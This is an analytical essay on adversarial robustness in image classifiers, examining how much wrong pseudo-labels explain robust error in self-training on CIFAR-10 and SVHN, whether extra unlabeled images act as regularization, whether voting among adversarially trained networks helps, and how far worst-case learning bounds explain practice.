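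Robust self-training returns a single network, so it is a proper learner. Attias and colleagues prove that proper learners can fail however many unlabeled examples they have, but their proof uses a class constructed for that purpose, so it is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs. The certified version instead takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, so the resulting classifier need not be a network of the original kind. It resembles the smoothed classifier in the tolerant learner of Ashtiani and colleagues, which also takes a majority vote over a region around the input.

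### How much of the error wrong pseudo-labels explain

One step in the proof for GRASS applies to any classifier, however it was trained. If the first classifier has standard error e, then

robust error on the true labels ≤ robust error on the first classifier's labels + e.

The two sides can differ only on inputs where the first classifier is wrong. The table applies this to the published results of Carmon and colleagues, and its last row is the second row minus the first.

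| | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | SVHN, changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| First network's error on test images | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Final network's robust error | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Final network's robust error on the first network's labels, at least | 33.5% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker can make the final network disagree with the first network's label on at least a third of the test images. The second stage was supposed to reproduce those labels robustly, and its failure to do so causes most of the final error. Even without an attack, the final network mislabels 10.3 percent of test images, so it must disagree with the first network on at least 6.3 percent of them.

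Wrong pseudo-labels can also lead the second stage to a worse classifier, so e counts twice in the GRASS bound, η + 2e + ε/3. Allowing 8 points for the direct and indirect effects together would still leave 29.5 of the 37.5 points unexplained. This second calculation is only a guide, because the network's training is not exact RERM and the error rate on the web pictures is unknown.

Experiments that replace pseudo-labels with true ones suggest that the total effect is smaller. True labels lower the robust error by only 0.4 points on SVHN and by 1.4 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Uesato and colleagues with 4,000 labels. On SVHN, certified accuracy against changes of up to 2/255 is 65.0 percent without the extra images, 69.7 percent when they have pseudo-labels, and 70.0 percent when they have true labels.

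The rest of the error could come from the limits of the network, imperfect training, or too few suitable images. Later work shows much of it is avoidable. Under AutoAttack, Carmon and colleagues' network has 59.5 percent robust accuracy, about 15 points below the best published result. But the later networks are larger and trained for longer on more images, so this comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

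When pseudo-labels are very inaccurate, the GRASS bound becomes useless even though training on them still helps. If 48 percent are wrong, the bound's 2e term alone is 96 points, but Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without unlabeled images. The theorem must hold even if another classifier in the class robustly reproduces every wrong label. Random mistakes are unlikely to form a pattern that a network can carry over to new images. With random wrong labels on about half of the images, the gain was 8.0 points. The mistakes of a real network used to produce pseudo-labels are more systematic, which may explain why the gain was slightly smaller at a similar error rate.

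### Labels, inputs or regularization

In the best-known result of 2019, Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added web pictures, which raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points over TRADES. They saved labels in a separate experiment, where 8,000 labels with unlabeled images matched supervised training on all 50,000. When they kept only a few thousand labels, the final network was slightly more accurate on unperturbed images than the network that had supplied its pseudo-labels, so the second stage of training must have corrected some of the first network's mistakes, as in the expansion theorem of Wei and colleagues. A better first network, trained with standard semi-supervised methods, might save even more labels.

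Another possible explanation for the 7.1 points is regularization, or keeping a network from fitting its training sample too closely. Overfitting was a problem. Carmon and colleagues reached only 50.8 percent robust accuracy when they trained on the labeled images alone with their self-training settings. Even with the TRADES settings and early stopping, robust accuracy was 8.4 points lower than with the web pictures.

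Two findings suggest that the selected pictures do more than prevent overfitting. Random pictures from the same web collection hardly improved robust accuracy, although they would also make the training set harder to memorize. Networks trained with random noise showed no overfitting on the labeled images, but the selected pictures still raised their certified accuracy by 5.2 points.

The theorems offer a third explanation, that robust learning needs more inputs from the right distribution. They also suggest how quickly the benefit should grow. If the avoidable part of the robust error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of images, adding 100,000 images to the original 50,000 should give about 60 percent of the improvement from adding 500,000. If the error shrinks as 1/n, the figure is 73 percent. Carmon and colleagues measured roughly half, but this is a weak test because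 they didn't adjust the adversarial training settings to each amount of data and the web pictures are not true draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution.

Generated images weaken the case that more inputs explain the whole gain. They add no new draws from the true distribution, yet in the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues they worked almost as well as the web pictures. They may instead act as a good regularizer that reflects the structure of photographs in a way random web pictures don't. The experiments show fairly clearly that missing labels were not the main obstacle, but it is unclear how much of the gain requires new photographs and how much could come from better use of the old ones.

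The inputs also helped much less when the network had no fixed pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues gained only 1.1 points from a stability penalty alone, so they added a term that rewards confident predictions, a common technique in ordinary semi-supervised learning. In a smaller network, increasing the weight of this term lowered robust accuracy from 53.6 to 15.4 percent. Pseudo-labels therefore seem to matter for training even though many can be wrong. But Uesato and colleagues gained much more from a stability penalty alone when they had few labels, so its benefit depends on the setting.

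### Voting among adversarially trained networks

Montasser cites the severe overfitting of adversarial training as a reason to study bagging. His theorem and Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem suggest a simple remedy of training several networks adversarially on random parts of the data and letting them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri list as an open question whether this would improve robustness on new inputs or reduce overfitting.

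Whether a majority vote improves robust accuracy depends on whether the same perturbation fools many networks. Suppose three networks each have a robust accuracy of 55 percent. If every perturbation that fools one of them fools all three, the vote's robust accuracy is also 55 percent. If no perturbation fools two of them, the vote is always right, even on images where an attacker could fool each network separately. For exact RERM and enough data, the bagging theorem guarantees that few inputs have a perturbation that fools half of the voters. The theorem gives no useful bound for a network whose VC dimension is far larger than its training set.

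The theorem also requires on the order of VC* voters. For networks built from threshold units, VC* is at most polynomial in the VC dimension, but that can still be millions. Carmon and colleagues needed 28 hours on four graphics processors to train one robust network. A useful vote might need far fewer networks, since the proof that about VC* calls are necessary relies on specially constructed classes. Binomial bagging trains each network on half of the data on average, which would probably make the individual networks less robust, and the vote would have to make up for that.

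*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested part of this idea by training networks on bootstrap samples, each containing about 63 percent of the distinct training examples, and combining their predictions by vote. The paper acknowledges that one of its two ways of computing attack gradients was incorrect for an ensemble. The work also predates AutoAttack, so it is weak evidence about robustness to current attacks.

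*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) used networks that were already robust and developed new attacks on their vote. A majority vote among three networks reached 57.32 percent robust accuracy, more than any of them alone. However, the networks came from three different robust training methods, and the improvement depended on their loss functions being diverse enough. Networks trained by one method on overlapping samples may be too similar for voting to improve robustness. No well-known experiment appears to combine adversarial training on random subsamples with strong attacks on the resulting vote.

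A single large network may already provide some of the benefit of a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging could be a form of overparameterization, which means giving a model more parameters than it needs to fit the data. They cite work showing that ensembles and single wider models are equivalent in one simplified setting, but they don't claim a formal equivalence for ordinary networks. Uesato and colleagues did find that deeper networks were more robust when trained with the same added images. But the smaller networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images, so the deeper ones may just have fit the data better.

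### What worst-case bounds can explain

These bounds are probably too loose to explain trained networks. They must hold even for distributions with coin-flip labels, which are nothing like photographs, and they give no guarantee for networks with more parameters than training examples. An exponential improvement to the supervised bound in 2026 did not make any existing network more robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri themselves contrast their result, that robust learning is no harder than ordinary learning in the worst case, with the large gaps between training and test robustness in practice.

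A bound can show which resource is scarce even when its numbers are useless. The analysis of GRASS uses labels only to reach good standard accuracy and relies on unlabeled inputs for the rest. This division matches the experiments, in which unlabeled images gave more than 90 percent of the gain from labeled ones. However, the match is weak evidence for the worst-case theory in particular, because the experiments came three years before GRASS, and the Gaussian model and the split into accuracy and stability lead to the same expectation.

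The inequality for wrong pseudo-labels is the most useful part of the theory for networks, because it doesn't involve the VC dimension and holds for a network of any size. It shows that better labels alone could not have removed most of the robust error on CIFAR-10. The sample bounds can't be used to calculate how many images a network needs. The guaranteed label saving depends on VC_U being much smaller than the VC dimension, and the experiments don't test whether this is true for networks. An experiment could look for that saving by giving the first stage information about the perturbation sets and checking whether it then needs fewer labels to reach the same standard accuracy.
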